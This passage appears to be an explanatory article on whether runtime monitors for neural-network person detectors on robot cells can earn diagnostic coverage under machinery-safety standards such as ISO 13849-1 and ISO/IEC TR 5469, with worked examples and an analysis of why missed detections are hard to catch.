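# Runtime uncertainty and out-of-distribution monitors as diagnostics for person detectors

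## What does diagnostic coverage measure, and what must a safety-rated person detector do?

A runtime monitor is a second check that runs beside a person detector and slows or stops a machine when the detector's output looks unreliable. The detector is a neural network that takes camera, depth or lidar data and outputs a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score for each box. Robot arms, driverless transport vehicles and other machines that share space with people can use such a detector in place of a fence or light barrier. The detector's most serious error is a miss, or false negative, in which it does not report a person whose presence matters for safety.

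Control engineers measure how good a built-in check is by its diagnostic coverage (DC), which is the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. The standards for machine controls sort DC into fixed bands, and a design with higher DC can reach a higher grade of reliability with the same components. Engineers developed the measure for hardware faults such as welded contacts, broken wires and faulty memory cells. Whether a check on a neural network can receive similar credit depends on how a safety function works and how a detector produces its bounding boxes.

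### From the camera to the motor

In a hypothetical factory cell, a robot arm moves metal parts between two stations on an open floor. A camera above the cell covers the surrounding floor, and an operator walks in six times an hour to clear scrap. The arm must slow down when someone approaches and stop before they can touch it. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has worked with a sister institute on a prototype of this kind. Their camera-based system distinguishes people from other moving objects, such as automated guided vehicles, so that the robot can adjust its speed.

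Some commercial products rely on measured distance instead. The start-up Sensory Robotics uses 3D time-of-flight sensing, which measures how long light takes to return from a surface. According to the company's announcement in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), the robot runs at full speed while the area is clear, slows as a person approaches and stops if someone or something gets too close. In Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*, the sensor-maker Sick describes its safeVisionary2 as the first time-of-flight camera certified to performance level c, the middle of five reliability grades. A distance sensor reacts to a pallet as readily as to a person. A learned detector can ignore the pallet, which avoids needless stops, but safety then depends on the network recognising every person.

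The main standard for such functions is ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). It treats the safety function as a chain that runs from the point where the safety-related input arises to the output of the power control elements, such as the main contacts of a contactor (a heavy-duty switch operated by an electrical signal). In the robot cell, the camera supplies the image, a processor runs the detector and works out whether anyone is too close, and a contactor cuts power to the motors. If any link fails, the arm may keep moving. The chain also includes monitoring equipment that performs diagnostics, so a designer who wants credit for a monitor has to treat it as safety-related.

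Before choosing any hardware, the designer writes a specification. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, lists what the specification must contain, including the event that triggers the safety function, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, the permitted response time and the demand rate. In a safe state, such as a monitored stop, the machine cannot injure the person. A demand is any event that requires the safety function to act. The operator in the example makes six demands an hour.

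### How a detector turns an image into boxes

The camera outputs a grid of pixel values. The network converts the grid into features, which are numerical descriptions of local patterns. At many positions, it computes a candidate box with four numbers for location and size, and a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. Most candidates lie on empty floor and have scores close to zero.

Software then discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold, say 0.5. Neighbouring positions tend to produce nearly the same box, so a single operator may still have a dozen boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. (Some newer designs train the network to output one box per person and leave this step out.) Thresholding and suppression can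 both remove a real person's box. A worker half hidden behind a rack may have a score of 0.4, and when someone stands directly behind a colleague, the software may delete one of their two boxes as a duplicate.

To measure how well the detector works, testers compare its boxes with the ground truth, meaning boxes that people have drawn around everyone in a set of test images. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

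IoU = area of overlap / area of union

If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is therefore about 0.67. Many benchmarks accept a match at an IoU of 0.5 or higher, and each box can match only one person.

Recall is the fraction of people present whom the detector matched, and the miss rate is one minus recall. If a test set contains 1,000 people and the detector matches 970, recall is 97% and the miss rate is 3%. Both figures depend on the thresholds. Lowering the score threshold can only add boxes, so recall rises or stays the same. But more boxes appear around coat racks and shadows, so the machine makes more unnecessary stops.

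Recall is the share of people in a test set that the detector finds, whereas the safety standards use the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. To convert recall into an hourly failure rate, an engineer needs to know at least how often people approach and how long they stay in the camera's view.

### Dangerous failures and the share that tests detect

A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from doing its job. A safe failure may halt production, but it leaves the function intact or brings about the safe state by itself, as Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a handbook on the standard's 2015 edition. If the contactor's contacts weld together, the failure is dangerous because the motors keep their power after a stop command. A burnt-out coil is a safe failure because it makes the contacts open, which stops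 the arm. A camera that freezes and keeps delivering the same picture of an empty floor has failed dangerously, although the images look normal. Where no better data exist, Hauke and colleagues suggest assuming that half of all failures are dangerous.

Engineers write the rate of dangerous failures as λ_D, usually per hour. Diagnostics divide it into a detected part, λ_DD, and an undetected part, λ_DU. Summed over all the components in question, the definition of diagnostic coverage is:

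DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D = Σλ_DD / (Σλ_DD + Σλ_DU)

The rate of undetected dangerous failures for one component is therefore λ_D × (1 − DC), according to Schneider Electric's glossary entry *DC*. The entry reproduces the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and that definition refers to dangerous *hardware* failures. This wording raises the question of whether the measure also applies to the mistakes of learned perception.

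Diagnostic coverage can be calculated from a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list every way a component can fail, estimate how often each failure occurs, and mark which ones the tests detect. ISO 13849-1 favours a simpler method, using Annex E, which lists typical test measures with conservative estimates of their coverage, based on four key values of 0%, 60%, 90% and 99%. Hauke and colleagues warn that the effectiveness of some measures depends heavily on the application. For example, fault detection by the process, where a fault is noticed because the machine's work goes wrong, can provide anywhere from 0 to 99% coverage.

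The standard then sorts the average coverage of the chain into bands:

| Band | Diagnostic coverage | Categories that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 60% | B and 1 |
| Low | 60% to under 90% | 2 and 3 |
| Medium | 90% to under 99% | 2 and 3 |
| High | 99% and above | 4 |

The simplified calculation uses only the lower end of each coverage band, so a design with 89% coverage gets the same credit as one with 60%.

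To count toward DC, a test must also bring about a safe state in time after detecting a fault, according to Hauke and colleagues. Lundteigen (2026) applies this requirement in *Machine safety*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. If diagnostics detect a dangerous failure but the machine does not go to its safe state, she counts that failure as undetected. By this method, a monitor that flags a missed person only after the arm has struck them would contribute nothing to DC.

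### Performance levels, integrity levels and categories

The quantity that all of this feeds into is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour of a safety function. ISO 13849-1 divides it into performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, its machinery counterpart, use safety integrity levels (SIL), of which machinery needs only the lowest three. Lundteigen sets the two scales side by side:

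| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or roughly 114 years of continuous running. A low PFH is not enough to reach this level, because the standard also sets requirements for software and for avoiding systematic failures. Systematic failures have a fixed cause in the specification, design or software, and they recur whenever the same conditions do.

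The performance level a safety function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Earlier standards for industrial robots required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions. The new ones have largely dropped that rule, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, and ISO 10218-2 now lists a default level for each safety function of a robot application. A designer of the camera cell would therefore look up the level for the particular function, though PL d remains a sensible starting assumption for an arm that can cause serious injury.

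A category describes the system's architecture, in particular what happens after a fault. Categories B and 1 have a single channel and no diagnostics, and Category 1 compensates with components that have a long record of reliable service. Complex electronics such as microprocessors do not generally qualify, so a processor running a neural network generally cannot use Category 1. Category 2 keeps the single channel and adds test equipment with its own output, so that a failed test can stop the machine. In Category 3, usually with two channels, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system must detect such a fault wherever reasonably practicable. Category 4 also requires the system to detect a single fault at or before the next demand on the safety function or, where it cannot, to keep working despite an accumulation of undetected faults.

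A detector with a monitor beside it most closely resembles Category 2, which can reach at most PL d. Hauke and colleagues consider coverage above 90% difficult to reach with external test equipment. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires at least 60% coverage in each part of the channel (input, logic and output), so excellent tests on the contactor cannot make up for an untested camera. The test channel's mean time to dangerous failure must also be more than half that of the channel it tests.

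To keep the test independent, the part of the test equipment that evaluates the results must also normally sit outside the functional channel. Hauke and colleagues reject a complete merger of the two, such as test equipment that exists purely as software. The same objection would apply to a monitor that is only extra code on the detector's own processor, however informative its output.

### A worked example

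Lundteigen calculates the coverage of a circular saw behind a door. When the operator opens the door, a proximity switch must cause a contactor to cut the motor's power. She assumes that the door opens once a minute during a 16-hour shift, or 350,400 times a year, and derives the failure rates from the number of operations that each part withstands. The tests detect 60% of the switch's dangerous failures and 75% of the contactor's. In units of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the sums are:

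| Component | Dangerous failure rate | Share detected | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity switch | 0.20 | 60% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Contactor | 2.00 | 75% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole channel | 2.20 | 73.6% | 1.62 | 0.58 |

The DC of the channel is 1.62 / 2.20, or 73.6%. The contactor affects this figure most because it fails ten times as often as the switch. Detecting every switch failure would raise the DC only to 77%, while detecting 93% of contactor failures would raise it to 90%. Coverage is a share of the failure *rate*, so a check that detects many rare faults but misses one common fault has low coverage.

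The undetected remainder is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a single channel, Lundteigen sets PFH equal to this remainder, which would put the saw within PL d, the level her risk assessment requires. This calculation assumes that the test equipment works and that every detected fault stops the blade. Lundteigen describes the 73.6% coverage as medium, but it is low according to her own table. Under the simplified method, a Category 2 design with low coverage and parts of this reliability reaches only PL c, so the saw would fall short of the required level.

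The robot cell has a longer chain. Suppose a camera (0.4) and a processor (0.6) replace the switch, tests detect 90% of the dangerous failures of each, and the contactor is unchanged. These rates are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The total is then 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, of which tests detect 0.36 + 0.54 + 1.50 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The DC is therefore 80%, and 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour remain undetected. The camera and processor rates cover only broken parts, so the total excludes cases where the intact network fails to recognise a person.

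### How often a test must run

A test that runs once a day offers little protection if people enter the cell every ten minutes, because the function can fail and someone can be injured long before the next test. According to DGUV's summary, the 2023 edition gives designers two options for Category 2. The test rate can be at least 100 times the demand rate, or the test can run immediately upon the demand and prevent the hazard.

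With six demands an hour, the first option requires 600 tests an hour, or one every six seconds. That is 100 times the demand rate. An exception in Annex K permits a factor of 25, or one test every 24 seconds. Hauke and colleagues estimate that this raises the probability of failure by at most about 10%. They write that below a factor of 25, whether testing has any effect essentially depends on when the tests occur relative to demands.

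Testing upon demand replaces the condition on test frequency with one on time. The system must detect the fault and bring the machine to a non-hazardous state before the person can reach the danger. The test's delay therefore adds to the separation distance, which is the minimum distance between person and machine that still allows a stop before contact. Hauke and colleagues count continuous testing as a special case of this option. A check that evaluates every camera image would fit here if the alarm comes early enough. When a test fails and the function requires PL d, the output of the test equipment must bring about a safe state and maintain it until someone has removed the fault. A warning alone can suffice only up to PL c, and only when a safe state is not practicable.

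None of these rules was written with neural networks in mind. DGUV points out that the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. In *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a set of slides for a local IEEE chapter, machinery-safety consultant Doug Nix objects that the standard permits AI in safety-related controls without giving guidance on its use or requirements for validating such systems.

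### What a monitor adds

A monitor runs alongside the detector and raises an alarm when its measurements indicate that the detector's output is unreliable. In a Category 2 architecture, it would serve as the test equipment, and its output could slow or stop the arm. Researchers usually report monitor recall, the share of the detector's misses for which the monitor raises an alarm. Monitor recall resembles DC, but equating the two requires a separate argument because recall counts misses in a test set and DC counts failures per hour. The drawback of a monitor is that it can raise false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled situations in which it raises an alarm.

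Most proposed monitors use one of three signals. Confidence is the network's estimate of how likely its output is to be right, and a monitor can raise an alarm when that estimate is low. Disagreement is the difference between the outputs of several models, or several runs of one model, on the same scene. If three networks detect a person beside the conveyor and a fourth detects no one, at least one is wrong. Novelty is the distance between the current input and the detector's training data, so a monitor might respond to steam, an unfamiliar protective suit or an unfamiliar camera angle.

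## Can diagnostic coverage be claimed for a learned detector's own mistakes?

Suppose a worker crouches beside the conveyor in the robot cell and the detector outputs no box. Damaged memory in the processor may have altered some of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Or the camera and processor may be working correctly, but the network gives the worker a score of 0.2, too low to produce a box, because its training images contained few crouching people. In both cases, the arm keeps moving at full speed.

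Diagnostics can find the memory fault without any information about the scene. The processor can compare a checksum of the network's weights with the correct value, or it can run the network on a stored picture of a standing person and check that the result has not changed. Engineers can estimate how often such chips fail and what share of the failures these tests detect, so they have both quantities in the DC formula. If the network is intact, both tests pass, even though the network misses this worker with the weights that the developers installed.

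Committees are still refining how standards treat memory faults. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026), a draft of the second part of ISO 13849, has a new annex on soft errors, which are flipped bits that leave the chip undamaged. The annex covers how to determine soft error rates and include them in the PFH estimate.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, says that deep networks have low vulnerability to soft errors. (The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* in 2024.) One method in the report injects faults into individual weights and estimates what fraction of the resulting failures is safe. Diagnostic coverage for memory faults therefore applies to a neural network much as it applies to any other program.

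### Why an intact network has no constant failure rate

Missing the crouching worker is a systematic failure. By the IEC 61508 definition, which TR 5469 reproduces, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate such a failure. A new processor would fix the memory fault, but the same network would still miss the same worker in the same posture and light. Eliminating that failure requires a change such as retraining, a lower score threshold or a different workplace layout.

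Hardware calculations usually treat λ_D as constant, which means that a processor is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any other hour of its service life. The misses of an intact network follow a different formula. If people enter the cell in situation s at a rate of d_s per hour, and the detector misses a share m_s of them, then:

misses per hour = Σ (d_s × m_s)

Training fixes m_s, but d_s depends on what happens in the factory. Assume that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 upright people and 1 in 5 crouching people. Assume also that a monitor catches 90% of the misses when the person is upright and 10% when the person is crouching. In ordinary production few people crouch in the cell, whereas during a week of maintenance half of them do. These invented figures give the following results:

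| Per 1,000 approaches | Ordinary production | Maintenance week |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching people | 5 | 500 |
| Misses of upright people | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Misses of crouching people | 1.0 | 100 |
| Misses per hour, at six approaches an hour | 0.012 | 0.60 |
| Monitor recall | 50% | 10% |

The rate of misses rises fiftyfold and monitor recall falls from 50% to 10%, even though the detector, the monitor and every other component are unchanged. A designer who tested on data from ordinary production would have measured 50% recall, with no indication that it could fall to 10%.

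According to TR 5469, models such as neural networks are often deterministic, but their output can seem probabilistic because the environment is complex and keeps changing. TR 5469 describes this as a new type of uncertainty, beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments. It also lists ordinary events that can shift a system's inputs away from its training data, such as a change of season, different lighting or a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. Any of these could change how often the detector misses people.

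Car makers have a separate standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It deals with performance limitations, where the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, while ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. In a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, for example, an experimental Uber vehicle sensed a woman walking her bicycle across the road, but its classification of her kept changing during the last five seconds before the collision. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), which describes the accident, mentions no broken sensor. ISO 21448 would class such a case as a functional insufficiency, and it directs engineers to look for the situations that expose one. It offers less help with acceptance limits. *Safety design concepts for statistical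 machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) notes that an annex to the standard's 2019 predecessor describes a training process for machine learning without setting specific criteria.

### Giving the monitor no credit

The strictest position is that developers cannot claim DC for a monitor that catches the network's own mistakes. This is the most natural reading of the existing texts, since IEC 61508 defines DC in terms of hardware failures. It also matches how developers treat ordinary programming errors. They follow a prescribed process rather than estimating how many bugs per hour a control program contains and claiming that a watchdog timer catches 90% of them. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a functional safety plan for this purpose. The plan identifies the activities from specification to validation and later modification, as well as the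 people responsible, the resources and the procedures.

Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current standards prohibit any design with an explicit probability of failing to meet its safety requirements. A detector with 97% recall is such a design. If they are right, a designer cannot fix this by adding a second component that also has a known probability of failure.

Good development practice does not remove the misses, which weakens this position. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even when its developers have followed the whole process correctly. They trace this to gaps at several stages of development. Engineers cannot write a complete specification from which to derive tests, they struggle to find the root cause of a wrong output, and they have to revalidate the entire system after each retraining because they cannot tell what the new weights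 have changed. TR 5469 gives the example of a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on the road, where it is unclear how a developer could define every possible case, such as a person in a wheelchair. A detector could therefore pass every process audit and still miss workers regularly, and the PFH calculation would not count those misses because it covers only broken parts.

A monitor can still be useful without being credited with DC. DGUV describes the requirement as avoiding *and controlling* systematic failures, and a monitor that stops the arm when the image looks unfamiliar is a plausible means of control, even though it adds no number to the calculation. Such additions fall under Usage Level C in TR 5469, which includes AI techniques that clearly provide extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The rest of the system must then reach the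 required performance level without the monitor, which is hard for a robot cell whose only means of finding people is the learned detector.

### Using monitor recall in place of coverage

Some engineers would rather measure a detector's misses than leave them out of the calculation. A worker is hurt just as badly whether the cause is a flipped bit or a gap in the training data, so a calculation that omits training gaps, the more frequent cause, is of little use. Although the network is deterministic, people approach the cell at unpredictable times and in unpredictable postures, so testers can count misses and treat them statistically.

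TR 5469 calls this approach statistical evaluation. The engineer treats the AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and calculates a confidence interval for its maximum error, since no hard upper bound is available. The test data can include rare events with severe consequences more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk. For human detection, the technical report recommends a large test database. The target failure rate and the confidence interval determine its size and coverage.

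The closest precedent is IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. Morikawa and Matsubara take from it a condition on P, the probability that the output stays within its safe range:

P > 1 − L/D

L is the highest permitted PFH and D is the number of demands per hour. In the robot cell, performance level d sets L at 10⁻⁶ and the operator makes six demands an hour. L/D is therefore about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which means the output may be dangerously wrong in only about one approach in six million. The specification defines performance classes from A to F. SIL 3 corresponds to class E, which permits a dangerous output with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

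A monitor could enter this condition in the same way that DC enters a hardware calculation. If the detector misses a share m of all approaches, and the monitor catches a share r of those misses in time to stop the arm, the pair would have to satisfy:

m × (1 − r) < L/D

The factor 1 − r has the same role as 1 − DC in the formula for undetected hardware failures. The strongest argument for an analogous measure is that it keeps the familiar arithmetic and replaces the hardware data with measurements of the detector and monitor.

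The analogy has weak points, though. Morikawa and Matsubara's example is a distance measurement with normally distributed errors, so they can calculate the probability of a large error. A missed person produces no distance measurement, so testers can't calculate the probability of a miss this way. They would have to count misses directly, and would need many millions of approaches to confirm a rate of one in six million. Morikawa and Matsubara add that the specification was not in wide use in 2020 and that each industry should discuss whether it suits machine learning.

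TR 5469 also cites a sensor specification of this kind, under the number IEC TS 62988-1, which is probably a misprint for the same document. According to TR 5469, the specification breaks person detection down into traceable requirements that apply whatever software technology is used, for example that a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement suits a distance sensor well, but the number of pixels on a worker is a poor guide to whether a learned detector will find them, since the network may detect a standing worker and miss a crouching one who covers as many pixels.

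The mix of situations can also change. The statistical method in TR 5469 assumes that test data and production data have sufficiently similar distributions, and maintenance week in the example above breaks that assumption. With hardware, a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives some protection against such surprises. DGUV notes that, in the 2023 edition, this analysis must generally be the basis for determining the DC in the actual application. A chip has a manageable list of failure modes, but a network's list would have to include postures, clothing, lighting, partial occlusion and combinations of all of these, and nobody can show that it is complete. TR 5469 mentions a variant for perception systems, called classification FMEA, which may help to organise the list but cannot prove it complete.

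A cautious designer could measure monitor recall separately for each known situation and claim only the lowest value. In the example, this is the 10% for crouching people, which falls in the band "none". The 50% average is also below the 60% threshold, but a different mix of situations could raise the average above 60% while the monitor still caught only one in ten of the detector's misses of crouching workers. An average over all approaches also hides the fact that these workers would face the same danger each time they did the same job. Ladkin writes that using statistical techniques to evaluate safety-related software is controversial in any case.

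Another way to borrow from hardware is to treat wrong outputs as component failures and add redundancy, as Morikawa and Matsubara do in one of their five design concepts. ISO 26262 requires no further safety measures against three or more independent hardware faults that occur together, and Morikawa and Matsubara suggest extending this rule to three or more separately designed networks. If three networks each missed 1% of people independently, all three would miss the same person only once in a million cases. But if all three development teams had used few images of crouching workers, the networks would probably fail together. The two authors therefore call for different models, training data and development teams, or for different kinds of input. They leave open whether the error rates of such networks can fall as low as those of hardware. TR 5469 adds separate labelling rules and different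 sensors to these measures, and it calls for the developer to show through simulation that the networks do not share a common cause of failure.

### Making the monitor a safety function of its own

A designer can avoid the question of coverage by giving the monitor full responsibility for safety. This is another of Morikawa and Matsubara's design concepts, and the one they consider most applicable in practice. A monitoring system outside the learned component checks that component's output or the feedback from the actuator. When it detects a dangerous situation, it stops the software or substitutes a safe value. The developers must show that the monitor and the learned component are sufficiently independent, and must analyse shared causes of failure and failures that spread from one to the other. The learned component then counts as not safety-related, and the monitor takes on the SIL the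 component would otherwise have needed.

A monitor is attractive because nobody has to estimate how often the network fails. The safety case concerns only the monitor, which can consist of conventional electronics and software with known failure rates, and developers can retrain the network without revisiting most of that case. Morikawa and Matsubara give their concepts rough scores from 0 to 3 for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work needed after retraining, with lower scores being better. The monitor totals 7 and threefold redundancy totals 11, although the monitor scores the full 3 points for hardware cost because it needs a system of its own.

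They map this concept to Category 2 of the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, alongside passages in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. The mapping is imperfect because, as DGUV explains, the 2023 edition makes fault detection in the functional channel the main feature of the category. If the detector counts as not safety-related, the monitor has no functional channel to test and becomes the safety function itself. It then needs its own performance level, its own category and, above Category 1, its own diagnostics, even if its hardware looks like test equipment.

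The difference also affects how much work the monitor's software requires. ISO 13849-1 grades its software measures by performance level, and DGUV reports that designers may apply the measures for one level lower to software in the test channel of Category 2. Morikawa and Matsubara require the full SIL for their monitor, so a developer who follows them could not use this concession. A designer has to decide which role the monitor plays, and cannot combine the lighter software rules for test equipment with the claim that the detector needs no integrity.

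A more basic problem is that integrity and effectiveness are separate properties. A high performance level means that a monitor's hardware and software will reliably do what its specification requires. A monitor specified to raise an alarm when the detector's confidence falls below 0.3 can do so without fault, yet raise no alarm for workers the detector misses while its confidence stays above that threshold. To carry out the safety function alone, the monitor must be able to detect the dangerous situation, which here is the presence of a person.

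TR 5469 describes an arrangement in which a supervision function without AI keeps a learned component within safe limits. In the robot cell, a time-of-flight distance sensor could stop the arm whenever anything came too close, while the learned detector adjusted the arm's speed further out. But the protected zone would have to allow for an arm moving at full speed, because the detector might miss a person and fail to slow it. The zone would then be almost as large as in a cell without the detector, and a pallet inside it would still stop production. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely mimics the limiter and no longer offers any benefit.

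If the designer instead chooses a second neural network to find people, the monitor has the same kind of systematic failures as the detector. TR 5469 permits a monitor that uses AI if the developer justifies its independence from the primary system. A separate safety function is therefore convincing where a conventional sensor can measure the hazard directly. It does not suit monitors that use confidence, disagreement or novelty, because these assess the detector's reliability rather than locate people. They are diagnostics in the ordinary sense, and their value depends on how many of the detector's misses they reveal.

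### Guidance and draft requirements

ISO 13849-1 does not settle which of these positions to take, since its software section has no specific requirements for AI. TR 5469 addresses AI more directly but creates no obligations. It states that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Germany has adopted TR 5469 as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

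The technical report classifies each use of AI along two axes, one of which is usage level. A detector that slows the arm automatically belongs to Usage Level A1, where AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. Level A2 covers uses without such decisions, and the report gives AI for diagnostic functions as an example. A learned monitor seems to belong in A2, but an assessor could reasonably assign it to A1 if its alarm stops the arm without human involvement. According to a note, the evaluation can also change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to safety or contributes only slightly.

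The other axis is the technology class. Class I consists of AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the technical report was published. Deep learning models probably fall into Class II or III, whereas the conventional software libraries that execute them can be Class I. For a Class II diagnostic, the report's table calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to work out from existing risk reduction concepts and the report's literature review.

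TR 5469 is more concrete about the architecture around a learned component. It describes a monitor that detects potentially unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler backup, which may be another controller or just a power cut. The monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs, outputs beyond a known boundary or unusual activity inside the network. Developers should consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults become visible during operation, how well different monitors perform and what the machine does after an alarm. The passage sets no minimum performance, but it warns that confidence needs careful calibration because classifiers often fail silently with an incorrect but confident output.

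Ladkin objects to how TR 5469 divides AI systems. In the wording he quotes, AI's capability comes from a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and might output a prediction. He argues that this division does not fit adaptive control, in which a neural network helps steer a machine and may keep learning during operation. In his example, NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, the network is part of the controller and produces commands for the actuators, so it is neither a passive store of knowledge nor a conventional query program. He writes that any safety function added to such a system has to sit between the controller and the actuators.

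This objection is weaker for a person detector. The detector outputs a prediction, which conventional software turns into a stop command, so a monitor has a clear place to act. The published text of TR 5469 also differs from the passage that Ladkin quotes, perhaps because he worked from a draft. It refers to a model and its parameters, and it identifies a major challenge for functional safety in learned parameters that are too complex to analyse. An adaptive controller fits that description more easily than the one Ladkin quotes.

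Ladkin also writes that, to judge safety, engineers need to know which queries the system will put to the model and whether the model is accurate on those queries. For a person detector, the query is whether anyone is in the current image, so the engineers need evidence for the postures and conditions that will occur in their robot cell. Ladkin calls the problem of expressing such evidence in terms of risk "the big question" and does not try to answer it. He also cautions that courts and other organisations treat such documents as a guide to professional practice even when they are purely informative. After an accident, a designer who had ignored the advice on monitors might have to explain why.

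ISO/IEC is preparing a successor that will contain requirements, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It began as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 the committee ended that project and divided the work into Part 1 (requirements), Part 2 (guidance) and Part 3 (examples of application). ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as new projects the same day, and DIN opened projects for their German adoption on 26 February 2025. According to ISO/IEC, the vote on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably before publication. DIN describes Part 1 as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so a machine builder would still need ISO 13849-1 and its rules on DC.

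IEC 61508 may change as well. Morikawa and Matsubara cite a table in its 2010 software part that does not recommend AI for fault correction. According to TR 5469, this entry is under review for future editions, as is the one on dynamic reconfiguration, which concerns systems that alter themselves during operation. Neither entry directly covers a monitor with fixed weights that only raises an alarm, since such a monitor does not correct the detector's output or change itself.

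## Why does a missed person leave so little trace in the output?

When a detector misses a person, it outputs no box and therefore no score for a monitor to examine. If it misses a worker crouching beside a conveyor, its output for that patch of floor is the same as for bare concrete. By contrast, if the detector draws a false box around a coat rack, a monitor can examine the box's position, its score and the image features behind it.

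Methods that judge boxes one at a time have the same gap. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability that a reported box is wrong. The method excludes missed objects from this estimate and counts them separately, because they have no internal representation tied to a predicted box. Even if every box in a frame has a low error probability, the detector may have missed someone standing in the cell.

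### Where the candidate disappears

The detector may have had a candidate box for a missed person at an earlier step, even though the final output has none. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced missed objects through two established detectors. Faster R-CNN first selects about 1,000 regions that seem to contain some object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. RetinaNet classifies a dense grid of preset boxes directly, with no selection step. An image of 640 by 480 pixels has 163,206 of these boxes.

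For each missed object, the researchers first looked for an adjusted box that overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. If that box scored at least 0.3 for the correct class, duplicate removal must have deleted it. If only a wrong class reached 0.3, the classifier had confused two classes. If no class reached 0.3, it had classified the object as background. If no adjusted box overlapped the object enough, the researchers checked whether a candidate box had done so before the adjustment. The shares below are for COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, on which Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

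| What went wrong | What remains inside the detector | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate fitted the object | No fitting box | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved a fitting candidate away | A fitting box from the earlier step | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took the object for background | Fitting boxes with low scores | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | A fitting box with the wrong label | 12.2% | 9.5% |
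| Duplicate removal deleted the fitting box | A correctly labelled box with a sufficient score | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Confusion with the background is by far the most common cause of missed detections. In these cases, Faster R-CNN had already selected the region as a likely object, so Miller and colleagues suggest that a warning system could look for such regions where the detector reports no box. In a factory, however, pallets and racks are objects too, so such a region would distinguish a missed worker from bare floor but not necessarily from a pallet.

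If no candidate fitted the person, a monitor has to use the image or the features computed from it. A wrong label is easier to handle because the output still contains a box. The arm could slow down for every labelled object, but it would then stop for pallets again. A detector trained only to find people has no other label to assign, so it would mistake these people for background instead.

Duplicate removal can delete a strong candidate. If two workers' boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.67, as in the earlier example, they exceed the usual limit of 0.5, and the software deletes the lower-scoring box even if its score is 0.85. But the software also deletes many boxes around every person it reports correctly, so a monitor would have to distinguish a second worker's box from an ordinary duplicate.

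Some of these misses are harmless in practice. Miller and colleagues also applied TIDE, a tool that sorts errors using only the output, and found that about 40% of the missed objects had a reported box that overlapped them but fitted poorly. A robot arm would probably still slow down for a worker whose box ends at the waist.

The shares also depend on the setting. In images from robots searching tunnels, 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's came from confusing objects with the background. When a humanoid robot watched someone rotate household objects, confusion between classes was the main cause. A monitor that works on benchmark photographs may therefore rely on the wrong trace in a particular factory. None of these shares is specific to people.

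### Detectors that output a fixed set of boxes

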